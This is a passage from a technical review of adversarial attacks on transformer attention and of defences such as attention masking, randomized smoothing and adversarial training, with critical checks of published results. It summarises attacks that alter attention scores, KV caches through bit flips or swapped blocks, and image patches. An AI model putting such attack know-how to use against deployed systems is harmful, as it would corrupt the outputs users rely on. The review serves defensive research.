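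The patch covered 0.5% of the image or less. For the vision transformer ViT-B at high resolution, an ordinary patch reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 13.2%, and a patch that also redirected attention reduced it to 1.9%. Redirecting attention helped the attacker much less against DeiT-B, a comparable model, where accuracy was 41.7% with the ordinary patch and 40.6% with the redirecting one. With DETR, a model that locates objects, a somewhat larger patch in one corner could suppress most detections elsewhere in the image. In one version of DETR, the detection score fell from 54.4 to 2.1 even when the attacker optimized only the first layer's attention scores.

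Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, instead spread faint noise over the whole image. They chose the noise so that the attention weights in the last layer overlapped as little as possible with the original ones. For comparison, they also chose noise that moved the model's embedding of the image, its overall numerical summary, as far as possible:

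| Task and measure | No attack | Noise aimed at attention | Noise aimed at the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with ViT-B/16, attack success rate | – | 86.4% | 97.9% |
| Captioning with BLIP-2, similarity to human captions (CIDEr) | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Segmentation with DINOv2 (ViT-S/14), overlap with correct regions | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Targeting attention did more damage than targeting the embedding in captioning and segmentation, but less in classification. Silva and colleagues argue that captioning and segmentation depend more on relations between parts of an image. Liong and colleagues give a similar explanation for HackAttend's weak results on sentiment classification. But the noise changes queries, keys and values together, whichever target the attacker chooses. The comparison therefore shows which target works better for designing noise, but it can't separate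 the effect of altered attention weights from that of altered content.

The attacks in this table differ in both what they alter and what the attacker must be able to do:

| Attack | What changes | Access needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAttend (Liong and colleagues) | Chosen attention scores, blocked with a mask | Parameters and write access to the computation | BERT-base |
| Altered keys (Hossain and colleagues) | Stored keys, through noise, zeroing or rotation | Write access to the KV cache | Mainly GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B, with DistilBERT as a stand-in |
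| CacheTrap (Al Nahian and colleagues) | One bit of a stored value | A public version of the model and a memory fault | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Flip in a shared block (Yamamoto and Matsuura) | One bit of a stored value that many requests use | A memory fault, simulated in software | Qwen3-8B |
| History Swapping (Ganesh and colleagues) | Whole blocks of stored keys and values | Read and write access to the KV cache | Qwen 3 with 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters |
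| Attention-Fool (Lovisotto and colleagues) | A small patch of the input image | Model internals to design the patch, then only the image | ViT, DeiT, DETR |
| Attention noise (Silva and colleagues) | Faint noise across the input image | Internals of the image model to design the noise, then only the image | ViT, CLIP, BLIP-2, DINOv2 |

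## Training a model with masked attention

Developers can also mask attention entries during training. If they mask a different set at each step, the model can't depend on any single entry and has to learn several ways to reach the same answer. It might then cope better when an attacker blocks an entry or changes a word.

BERT's training already includes something similar, because it applies dropout to the attention weights at a rate of 10%. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a survey, gives the standard formula:

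$$\text{output} = \text{Dropout}(\text{softmax}(S))\,V$$

$S$ is the matrix of attention scores. During training only, dropout sets each attention weight to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$.

That fixed factor keeps the average weights the same over many training steps, whereas blocking scores before the softmax changes them. Suppose a mask blocks each entry half the time in the earlier row, where "brilliant", "slow" and "film" had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving out the cases where it blocks all three, the average weights are 0.406, 0.325 and 0.269. The model therefore trains with flatter attention than it will have once the masks are removed.

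### DropAttention

In *DropAttention*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed a form of dropout for attention. They argued that a sentiment classifier usually relies on one or a few emotional words and ignores other informative patterns. One version of their method zeroes single attention weights, and the other zeroes a whole column of weights, so that no token in that head can attend to the chosen token.

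Both versions can also remove several neighboring entries at once. If a mask hides only one word of a phrase, the next layer can often recover its content from the surrounding words. The programmer sets a drop rate $p$ and a window size $w$, and the program starts a window at each entry with probability $p/w$.

DropAttention then divides each row by the sum of its remaining weights, so that the row sums to 1 again. The researchers compared this with dropout's fixed factor:

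| Dataset | No dropout | Columns, row sum restored | Columns, fixed factor | Single entries, row sum restored | Single entries, fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews (CR) | 80.00% | 82.75% | 78.25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 76.92% | 78.80% | 77.30% | 78.51% | 75.33% |
| Question types (QC) | 88.40% | 90.80% | 89.60% | 89.60% | 88.80% |
| AG's News topics | 88.13% | 88.87% | 88.49% | 88.66% | 88.47% |

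Restoring the row sum was never worse than not restoring it. However, both methods used the same drop rates and window sizes, apparently the ones that worked best with the row sum restored, which would favor restoring it.

Ordinary dropout could also have produced some of the improvement over the first column. In a separate test on AG's News, accuracy was 88.13% without dropout, 88.43% with ordinary dropout, 88.50% with DropAttention and 88.70% with both. In translation, ordinary dropout helped more than DropAttention, but using both was again best.

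Lin and colleagues also found that higher drop rates and larger windows spread each head's attention over more tokens and made the heads more alike. They concluded that this can make a model more robust, but they didn't test any model against an attack.

### Masking before or after the softmax

*DropKey* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) moves dropout in vision transformers from the attention weights to the attention scores, so that it works like an ordinary attention mask.

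Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, proved that DropKey and DropAttention compute the same output when they block the same entries. DropAttention divides the remaining weights by their sum, which cancels the softmax's original denominator:

$$\frac{e^{s_i} / \sum_{\text{all}} e^{s_k}}{\sum_{\text{open}} e^{s_k} / \sum_{\text{all}} e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{\text{open}} e^{s_k}}$$

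The two methods can still train a model differently, depending on whether the programmer lets gradients flow through DropAttention's division or treats the divisor as a constant. The original paper does not specify which. The methods are identical if gradients flow through the division, but treating the divisor as a constant gives the wrong gradients for the output the model computed.

For example, blocking "brilliant" raises the weight of "slow" from 0.3 to 0.6. The correct gradient of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Treating the divisor as a constant gives 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.5, or 0.42, instead. It also gives the score for "brilliant" a gradient of −0.3, although that score had no influence on the output.

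Wang and colleagues tested both methods on RoBERTa-large, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. The average score on four language tasks was 90.60 without either method. It rose to 91.59 when they used DropKey to block single scores before the softmax, but only to 90.89 with DropAttention and a constant divisor. Most of the difference came from RTE, a small dataset where results varied widely between runs. On SST-2, DropKey's improvement of 0.23 points was no larger than the variation between runs.

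### How much of S-Attend is new

S-Attend, the defence that Liong and colleagues propose alongside HackAttend, randomly blocks attention entries in every head during fine-tuning, each with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The researchers first considered training on masks from HackAttend, but storing a mask for every head and layer would take a lot of space or slow down training, so they used random masks, which don't have to be stored or searched for.

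The published description of S-Attend is only a few sentences long. It refers to masking attention "weights", while the paper's introduction refers to smoothing "scores". HackAttend's masks act before the softmax, so S-Attend's probably do too. If they acted after it, with dropout's usual fixed scaling factor, S-Attend would be BERT's existing attention dropout at a different rate.

| Method | Entries removed in training | What happens to the rest of the row |
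|---|---|---|
| BERT's attention dropout | Random single entries, 10% | Multiplied by a fixed factor |
| DropAttention | Random single entries, columns or windows | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
| DropKey | Random entries, fewer in higher layers | Rescaled by the softmax |
| S-Attend | Random single entries in all heads, 10%, 20% or 50% | Probably rescaled by the softmax |

If S-Attend masks before the softmax, it computes the same outputs as DropAttention with single entries and a window size of 1. Liong and colleagues say they are the first to discuss perturbing and smoothing self-attention, but they do not cite DropAttention or DropKey. They cite Wu and colleagues, whose experiments had already included random masks in every layer of BERT. *Explicit Dropout* (2026), which proposes a dropout method without randomness, treats DropAttention and DropKey as established ways of applying dropout within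 attention. The newer part of S-Attend is its evaluation, which tests whether random masking protects a model against word-substitution attacks and HackAttend.

The masks are much larger than those in HackAttend. In a 25-token sentence, a rate of 0.5 removes about 45,000 of BERT-base's 90,000 attention entries. But if the program picks entries independently in each head, almost every pair of tokens stays connected through at least one head in each layer. The chance that all 12 heads in a layer block the same entry is $0.5^{12}$, or about 1 in 4,000, and at a rate of 0.1 it is one in a trillion. The model can therefore learn to repeat a connection across heads without learning to use different words. Dropping the same columns in every head would do more to make the model rely on other words.

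Liong and colleagues think S-Attend makes the model use more of its components and capture the meaning of the whole text. Their evidence is an attention map for the film review in which BERT-Attack changed "solid" to "hard". The model trained with S-Attend still labeled the review positive, which they attribute to its focus on "midlife" and "crisis". Neither word suggests a good film, so this shift in attention doesn't explain why the label stayed positive.

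### Learning the most damaging mask

Random masks mostly remove attention entries that don't matter to the prediction. Adversarial Self-Attention (Wu et al., 2022) trains a second component, called the adversary, to find masks that change the model's prediction as much as possible while blocking few entries. The model learns to make the same prediction with and without the mask.

They measure the change with KL divergence, written $D$. If $x$ is the text, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\eta$ the adversary's parameters, the adversary looks for

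$$\max_\eta\; D\big[p(y|x,\theta),\; p(y|x,\mu(x,\eta),\theta)\big] - \tau\,\|\mu(x,\eta)\|_1$$

Here $\|\mu\|_1$ is the amount of masking, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty on it. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and a mask that blocks 10% of the entries lowers this to 0.6. The divergence is about 0.23. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and the penalty is $\tau$ times the share of entries blocked, the mask's score is 0.23 − 0.03, or 0.20. A mask that blocks 50% of the entries and produces a divergence of 0.30 scores only 0.15, so the smaller mask is better.

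The formula in the paper has a plus sign before $\tau$, which would reward the adversary for blocking more entries. But according to the text, the adversary should block as few as possible, and a lower $\tau$ produces more masking. The plus sign would be correct if the program used 1 for an open entry and 0 for a blocked one.

Each layer has its own adversary, which produces a mask in three steps:

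1. It multiplies the layer's input vectors by two learned matrices of its own, which gives a second set of queries and keys.
2. It takes their dot products and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, as ordinary attention does.
3. It turns each result into a decision to block the entry or leave it open. A mathematical technique called reparameterization lets gradients pass through this yes-or-no choice.

HackAttend has to search for a new mask for every text. The adversary learns a general rule for producing masks and needs no search.

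Training adjusts the model to reduce the divergence and the adversary to increase it. This would normally take two backward passes, with one side frozen each time. Wu and colleagues need only one because they add a gradient reversal layer, which leaves values unchanged in the forward pass but flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The model minimizes the sum of this divergence and its ordinary loss on the unmasked text.

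### Results of Adversarial Self-Attention

The method raised BERT-base's average score on seven language tasks from 76.4 to 77.6 and RoBERTa-base's from 79.7 to 81.0. Scores rose on every task. For BERT-base, the gains ranged from 0.9 points on SST-2 to 2.0 on WNUT-17, which tests how well a model finds rare names in social media posts.

Wu and colleagues also used three tests designed to be difficult for language models. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, such as one about traveling from Leeds to York and one about traveling from York to Leeds. In ANLI, people wrote examples specifically to fool earlier models. The third test was HellaSWAG:

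| Test | BERT-base | BERT-base with the adversary | DeBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 81.7% | 87.7% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| ANLI | 48.0% | 50.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| HellaSWAG | 39.7% | 40.8% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

All three tests are fixed, and nobody attacked the trained models. The scores therefore do not measure accuracy under attack, although the researchers describe them as robustness results.

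On PAWS-QQP, the improvement shrank from 6.0 points for BERT-base to 0.3 for DeBERTa-large, a stronger encoder that had little room left to improve. DeBERTa-large had plenty of room to improve on ANLI, but the gain still fell from 2.4 to 0.6 points. This is limited evidence that the method helps less as models improve, because it comes from only one stronger model.

Accuracy also depends on the strength of the adversary. Wu and colleagues tried three values of $\tau$, and accuracy on HellaSWAG was highest with the strongest adversary, while accuracy on DREAM was highest with the weakest. They interpret this as a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

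### How much of the gain needs the adversary

Wu and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ways of choosing the mask. The first blocked entries at random at a fixed rate. The second also blocked entries at random, but varied the rate to follow the pattern the adversary had learned. The third always blocked the largest attention weights. All three kept the training term that makes masked and unmasked predictions agree.

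| Masks in training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSWAG | WNUT-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Random, fixed rate | 86.1 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| Random, learned schedule | 85.4 | 40.2 | 48.7 |
| Largest weights | 84.6 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| Adversary | 87.7 | 40.8 | 49.8 |

Random masks at a fixed rate produced 4.4 of the 6.0 points gained on PAWS-QQP and 0.8 of the 1.1 on HellaSWAG, both about 73%. On WNUT-17, they produced only 0.4 of the 2.0 points, or 20%. The adversary therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain on the first two tests and most of it on the third.

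The figure of a quarter is uncertain. If the spreads reported for the five runs are standard deviations, the difference between random and adversarial masks is nearly three standard errors on WNUT-17 but a little under two on both PAWS-QQP and HellaSWAG, which is not conclusive. Random masks might also have done better at higher rates, since the researchers tried only 5% and 10%, while the best S-Attend models used 20% and 50%.

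Masking the largest weights did worst of the four strategies, and Wu and colleagues call it harmful. But it still beat ordinary training by 2.9 points on PAWS-QQP and slightly on HellaSWAG, and did worse only on WNUT-17. A large weight does not always mean a large effect, and this strategy hides the model's strongest connections every time, while random masks hide them only occasionally.

Even poorly chosen masks helped on PAWS-QQP, which suggests that some of the gain comes from training the model to make consistent predictions. The unmasked model in the table has neither the extra masks nor the consistency term, so the consistency term may account for part of the 73% credited to random masks. Training with the consistency term but no extra masks would show how much.

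The consistency term also accounts for most of the extra training time, because the model has to process each text twice, once without a mask and once with it. On texts of 512 tokens, Wu and colleagues measured about twice the ordinary training time, although they write that their method has no training overhead. Random masks with the same term would still need both passes and would save only the time the adversary takes. S-Attend uses random masks without such a term, so it should add very little time.

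### Do these methods spread attention out?

If masking makes a model learn several routes to a prediction, its attention should become less concentrated. Lin and colleagues found this with DropAttention, but Wu and colleagues report almost the opposite. On the sentence "it has all the excitement of eating oatmeal", an ordinary BERT model attended strongly to many words and misclassified the review. The model trained against the adversary concentrated on "excitement", "eating" and "oatmeal" and classified it correctly.

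This example covers one sentence and one head, while Lin and colleagues measured averages. Both findings could still be correct. Random masking makes every connection unreliable, so a model benefits from spreading its attention. The adversary mainly blocks connections that the prediction depends on, so the model might stop attending strongly to words that only seem informative. Measuring attention in the same way after both kinds of training would test this explanation.

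### Why the two studies find weakness in different layers

The adversary blocked the most entries in the lowest layers and progressively fewer in higher ones, while HackAttend succeeded most often in layer 12, except on SST-2. The two methods measure different things. The adversary is penalized for every entry it blocks, so the share it blocks shows how many entries in a layer are worth blocking despite the penalty. HackAttend blocks a fixed share and records where the answer first changes. A layer with a few critical entries would therefore look safe by the adversary's measure but vulnerable by HackAttend's.

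The last layer should look like this, because only the classification token's row can affect the answer there. In a 25-token text, that row holds 4% of the entries, so an adversary that minimizes its penalty gains nothing by blocking more than 4%, however fragile the layer is. HackAttend's 1% limit is enough to block a quarter of the row.

This explains a low share in layer 12 but not the gradual decline in the layers below it. In those layers, the adversary's masks may make each other redundant, because the adversary blocks entries in all layers at once. Once a mask in layer 1 has kept a word's content from spreading, blocking the same connection in layer 8 has little further effect. HackAttend probably masks one head at a time, so its masks don't make each other redundant. The attacked models also differ, since only the adversary's had learned to resist masks.

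Wu and colleagues' explanation is that token vectors become more alike in the upper layers. If so, the value vectors there should also be similar, and blocking one should hardly change a row's output. That fits the adversary's pattern, but HackAttend should then do poorly in layer 12. The order in which HackAttend searches the layers may explain some of its successes there. Applying the adversary's masks to one layer at a time, on a model not trained against them, would allow a direct comparison.

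DropKey also lowers its drop rate with each layer, so it masks more in the lower layers. Li, Hu and colleagues found this useful for images. For text, the schedule that Wu and colleagues copied from their adversary did worse than a fixed rate on two of three tests, so there is little evidence that developers should concentrate masks in the lower layers.

### Larger models and newer methods

Masking can hurt a model that has not yet learned what to attend to. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a small text-generating model from scratch with new random masks at every step. With the masks removed after training, the model's perplexity (lower means better next-token prediction) was 78.2, compared with 37.3 for a model trained without masks. The masked model's attention was also flatter, which Aquino-Michaels interprets as the model adapting to the noise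 instead of forming concentrated patterns.

These masks were probably much denser than S-Attend's, since the study's standard setting keeps only 64 of 512 positions in each row. S-Attend also starts from a pre-trained model. The result is therefore a reason for caution about heavy masking from the start of training, but it is not evidence against lighter masking during fine-tuning.

The same study may help explain why random masks did nearly as well as the adversary's on two tests. Aquino-Michaels added a component that learned which entries to keep, and compared it with one that made fixed random choices. Perplexity was 48.7 with learned choices and 49.8 with random ones when the rest of the model was trained alongside these components, but 37.3 and 46.9 when the rest of the model was frozen. A model that can adjust to its masks apparently compensates for poor ones. The comparison with Wu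 and colleagues' adversary is loose, because the adversary is trained to mislead the model and Aquino-Michaels's component was trained to help it.

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pre-training. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without it did better on language modeling, grammar and question answering when they saw each training text only once. The paper also suggests that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. Attention masking is supposed to create similar redundancy, but the models trained with dropout performed worse.

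Masks are more promising in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and models can easily overfit them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with a method that masks columns of attention scores, applies dropout to the feed-forward network and encourages consistent predictions. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.3% on RTE and from 88.7% to 89.5% on MRPC. They did not test the masks separately on this model or attack it.

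Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionDrop*, do report a test against attacks, but on images. Their method randomly picks some of the highest scores in each row and sets them to 0 instead of minus infinity. As with the zeroed keys in a KV cache, this does not remove the connection. The attack, called PGD, changes an image's pixels in small steps that follow the gradient:

| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy under PGD |
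|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 93.5% | 43.1% |
| R-Drop (ordinary dropout with consistent predictions) | 94.1% | 45.7% |
| Masked scores | 94.5% | 47.2% |
| Masked scores with consistent predictions | 94.8% | 48.2% |

R-Drop alone achieved about half of the total gain under attack, which again suggests that consistent predictions matter as well as masks. But image classifiers without adversarial training usually fall to nearly 0% accuracy under PGD at this strength, so the baseline's 43.1% suggests that the attack was weak. Baig and colleagues also present a bound on their method's errors, but it compares random scores with a distribution that allows only the original ones. This makes one term infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. They also call their method the first of its kind, although DropAttention preceded it by six years.

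*Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) hides random input tokens instead of attention entries. The aim is similar, to stop heads from relying on superficial cues, but hiding a token removes its content from every head and from the residual connection, so the model has to use other words. Masking attention entries independently in each head does not ensure this.

### Attention smoothing and randomized smoothing

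Liong and colleagues call S-Attend a smoothing technique, but it has little in common with randomized smoothing, an established defence with a similar name. S-Attend uses random masks only in training and then makes one ordinary prediction for each input. When a model is in use, randomized smoothing makes predictions on many altered copies of each input and returns the most common one. This can guarantee that no attack within a specified limit will change the answer.

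Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied the idea to word substitution. Their program replaces each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, and BERT classifies many such versions of the text. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the set of possible replacements, but the old and new sets overlap. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap for word $i$, expressed as a share of the set, no combination of swaps can change a label's share of the vote by more than

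$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The answer is safe if the winning label leads by more than $2q_X$, because an attack can at most lower that label's share of the vote by $q_X$ and raise another label's by the same amount. Suppose the vote is 80% to 20%, a lead of 0.6, and the attacker can swap three words, each with an overlap of 0.9. Then $q_X$ is 0.271 and the required lead is 0.542, so the answer is safe. With a fourth such word, the required lead rises to 0.688, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

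On IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 87.35% of texts, even if an attacker swapped every word that had a synonym. An ordinary BERT model got 91% right without an attack and 20.1% under TextFooler. The guarantee covers only synonyms in a list fixed in advance, and it is statistical, because the program estimates the vote from a sample.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended such guarantees to attacks that reorder, insert or delete words, using a different kind of random change for each kind of attack. On average, it guaranteed correct answers for 81.7% of texts.

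S-Attend's masks could support a guarantee too, if the model voted over many random masks when in use. Suppose each entry is blocked independently with probability $\alpha$, and the correct label wins a share $s$ of the vote. If an attacker then blocks $k$ chosen entries permanently, the label's new share is at least

$$\frac{s - (1 - \alpha^k)}{\alpha^k}$$

This holds because a fraction $\alpha^k$ of the random masks already blocked all $k$ entries, and in the worst case every wrong vote came from those masks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$, the share is at least 0.8 for one blocked entry, 0.6 for two and 0.2 for three. For sentences with such a clear vote, a sentiment classifier would therefore be safe against any two blocked entries, which would rule out HackAttend's single-entry attacks on SST-2. HackAttend's masks at 1% block about nine entries on that dataset, far more than two.

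## Attention masking and adversarial training compared against word attacks

Liong and colleagues report that S-Attend protects BERT-base against word-substitution attacks about as well as adversarial training does. If so, it would take less compute, because random attention masks don't require the gradient searches that adversarial training depends on. The evidence comes from the ReClor and DREAM tasks, where they compared S-Attend with adversarial data augmentation and two adversarial training methods, FreeLB and CreAT.

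### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training example, then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite it. Words can't change by small amounts, so most methods for text change the word embeddings instead. If $X$ holds the embeddings of a text, $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is the change, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

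The inner part finds the change $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer part finds parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

No formula gives the worst $\delta$, so the program approximates it with PGD, the same procedure that attackers use on images. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a fixed distance along it. If $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it to length $\epsilon$. Suppose a text had only two embedding components, with a constant gradient of (3, 4), a step size of 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.15. The gradient has length 5, so the first step takes $\delta$ from zero to (0.06, 0.08). The second step would take it to (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, so the program shrinks it to (0.09, 0.12).

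Every step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, which makes the method slow. A backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also provide the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Plain PGD training uses only the parameter gradients computed after the search is over. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages them over all $K$ passes and then updates the model once, so the model learns from $K$ versions of each text. The first version has only random noise added, so with $K = 2$ the model trains on one random change and one that has followed the gradient for a single step.

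Zhu and colleagues also keep the same dropout choices through all $K$ passes, because each step would otherwise target a slightly different network. For RoBERTa-large on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, this raised the score from 69.3 to 71.1. Combining FreeLB with S-Attend's random attention masks would probably require keeping those masks fixed through all $K$ passes too.

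FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not resistance to attacks. It raised BERT-base's average GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, but it was not tested against word attacks. The FreeLB paper argues that changing embeddings is strictly more powerful than changing text, because embeddings can move to points that correspond to no word. This is true only if $\epsilon$, the limit on the size of the change, is large enough, since a small $\epsilon$ can exclude the embeddings of near-synonyms that a word attack can use.

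### CreAT

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, found that ordinary adversarial training helped BERT-base on some tasks and hurt it on others, raising accuracy by 1.2 points on SST-2 but lowering it by 3.4 on HellaSWAG. They traced the difference to which part of the model the perturbations disturbed. On DREAM and HellaSWAG, the perturbations raised the loss sharply but moved the encoder's output vectors barely more than random noise did. The perturbations mostly affected the small output layer, so training on them left the encoder nearly as fragile as before.

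CreAT therefore rewards perturbations that also shift the encoder's output, $h$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon}\; D\big[q(y|X),\; p(y|X+\delta,\theta)\big] - \tau\, S\big[h(X),\; h(X+\delta)\big]$$

$D$ is the divergence between the correct answer $q$ and the model's prediction $p$, and $S$ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without the perturbation. Suppose one perturbation gives a divergence of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.95, while another gives a divergence of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.60. Ordinary adversarial training selects the first. With $\tau = 1$, CreAT scores them at −0.15 and 0.10 and selects the second. The model then trains on the original and the perturbed text with equal weight.

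Wu and colleagues' CreAT raised BERT-base's accuracy on DREAM from 63.0% to 66.0%, compared with 64.1% for FreeLB. In a separate test on DREAM, they dropped the divergence term and only pushed the encoder's output away from its original value. Accuracy was still 65.0%, a point above ordinary adversarial training. CreAT's perturbations also changed the attention weights much more than ordinary adversarial perturbations did. CreAT therefore partly trains the model on disturbed attention, although it never changes an attention score directly.

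### Adversarial data augmentation

The simplest defence is to attack the training texts with a program such as TextFooler, add the altered versions with their original labels, and train on everything. It works with real words, so no embedding limit applies. But the developer has to choose an attack in advance, and the labels are wrong whenever a substitution changes the meaning.

If the developer generates the adversarial texts only once, the model can learn to handle those texts in particular. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) instead attack the current version of the model before each round of training and use altered texts equal to 20% of the training set. Using more did not help. Their method, A2T, works much like TextFooler but is faster. It ranks words by gradient and replaces them with near-synonyms.

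The protection is strongest against the attack used in training. On IMDB film reviews, A2T training reduced the A2T attack's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, but reduced TextFooler's only from 85.0% to 66.0%.

### The results on ReClor and DREAM

Liong and colleagues compared all of these with S-Attend at three masking rates. The table gives accuracy on the original questions and on versions altered by TextFooler (TF) and BERT-Attack (BA):

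| Training | ReClor, clean | ReClor, TF | ReClor, BA | DREAM, clean | DREAM, TF | DREAM, BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB | 50.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| CreAT | 49.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 65.0% | 55.1% | 55.2% |
| Augmentation with TextFooler | 47.8% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 54.1% |
| Augmentation with BERT-Attack | 47.4% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
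| S-Attend, 10% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 63.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| S-Attend, 20% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| S-Attend, 50% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 52.8% |

Liong and colleagues treat 50% as S-Attend's best rate on ReClor and 20% as its best on DREAM. At those rates, S-Attend beats FreeLB by 1.2 and 1.6 points on ReClor and trails it by 1.6 and 1.4 points on DREAM. These averages can fairly be called "on par", and the differences are too small to rank the methods.

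The ReClor scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits a set of 500 questions, so S-Attend leads FreeLB by six questions against TextFooler and eight against BERT-Attack. If exactly one of the two models is right on 100 of the 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 questions, or 2 points. DREAM's development set has about 2,000 questions, so the same rate of disagreement gives a standard error of about 1 point. On these assumptions, the TextFooler results are compatible with S-Attend being anywhere from 3 points worse than FreeLB to 5 points better on ReClor, and from nearly 4 points worse to slightly better on DREAM.

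Randomness in training also makes the comparison less certain. Liong and colleagues report one figure for each model and don't give the variation between runs. In the CreAT experiments, BERT-base's accuracy on DREAM varied by 0.6 to 0.9 points between runs, depending on the training method. If both methods varied by 0.9 points, the difference between one run of each would typically be off by about 1.3 points. The ReClor results also look noisy. Masking 10% of attention entries lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while masking 50% raised it by 1.0, and there is no obvious reason why light masking would do more harm than heavy masking.

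Choosing the best of three rates after seeing the results also favors S-Attend. An error of 2 points in the difference between two models means an error of about 1.4 points for each model. The best of three equally good models would then score about 1.2 points above their true accuracy on average, which is as large as S-Attend's lead over FreeLB under TextFooler on ReClor. At a fixed rate of 20% for both tasks, S-Attend ties with FreeLB on ReClor and trails it on DREAM. At 50%, it leads on ReClor but trails by 3.2 and 2.3 points on DREAM.

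The competing methods might also have scored higher with better tuning. Liong and colleagues do not report how they tuned them, and FreeLB is sensitive to its settings. In the CreAT experiments, FreeLB's accuracy on HellaSWAG was 36.6% with one step size and 39.8% with another. CreAT added 3.0 points to clean accuracy on DREAM in those experiments, but only 0.3 in the S-Attend comparison.

S-Attend does better when compared with data augmentation. On ReClor at the 50% rate, it is at least 3.4 points ahead under either attack, and on DREAM at the 20% rate, it keeps at least 7 points more clean accuracy. Liong and colleagues write that training on adversarial texts always causes a large loss of clean accuracy, but other studies contradict this. A2T slightly raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB, from 93.97% to 94.49%. Multiple-choice questions may be a harder case, because changing one word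 in an argument can make a different answer correct.

The table leaves out SST-2 and HellaSWAG, the other two tasks that Liong and colleagues attacked with HackAttend. Leaving out SST-2 matters more, because sentiment classification is a standard test for word attacks and the paper's only example of S-Attend resisting a word attack comes from that dataset.

### Texts altered in advance

A larger problem is that Liong and colleagues appear to have attacked the ordinary model once and reused the resulting texts on every other model. The paper describes the altered questions as "adversarial augmented test sets". In the published code, a separate command generates a test set, and it takes the names of an attack and a task as input but not the defended model to attack.

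The scores also suggest that the attacks could not keep querying the defended models. On ReClor, the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 0.8% under TextFooler, while every defended model stays within 2.4 points of its clean accuracy. The model trained on TextFooler's texts scores 47.8% on both the original questions and those altered by BERT-Attack. An attacker who could keep querying that model would almost certainly have changed some of its correct answers, especially since BERT's margins on ReClor seem thin.

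A fixed adversarial test set makes any model other than the one it was made for look more robust than it is. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts tend to lie just past the attacked model's decision boundary. In the earlier example, the attack on "The plot is dull and the acting flat" stopped when the probability of "negative" fell to 0.41. Another model might give "negative" a probability of 0.55 for the same altered sentence and so classify it correctly, although one more substitution would have fooled it too.

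The ordinary model is also at a disadvantage because it had already missed 241 of the 500 ReClor questions before any alteration. Those questions did not need to be attacked, so they probably went into the set unchanged, and the ordinary model scores zero on them by construction. If another model got 30% of them right, it would gain 72 questions, or more than 14 points, without being any more robust.

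The comparison lacks a control, which would be a second ordinary BERT trained in the same way from a different random seed. If that model also scored close to 50% on the altered ReClor questions, the table would contain no evidence that any defence works. Adding the control would take one more fine-tuning run.

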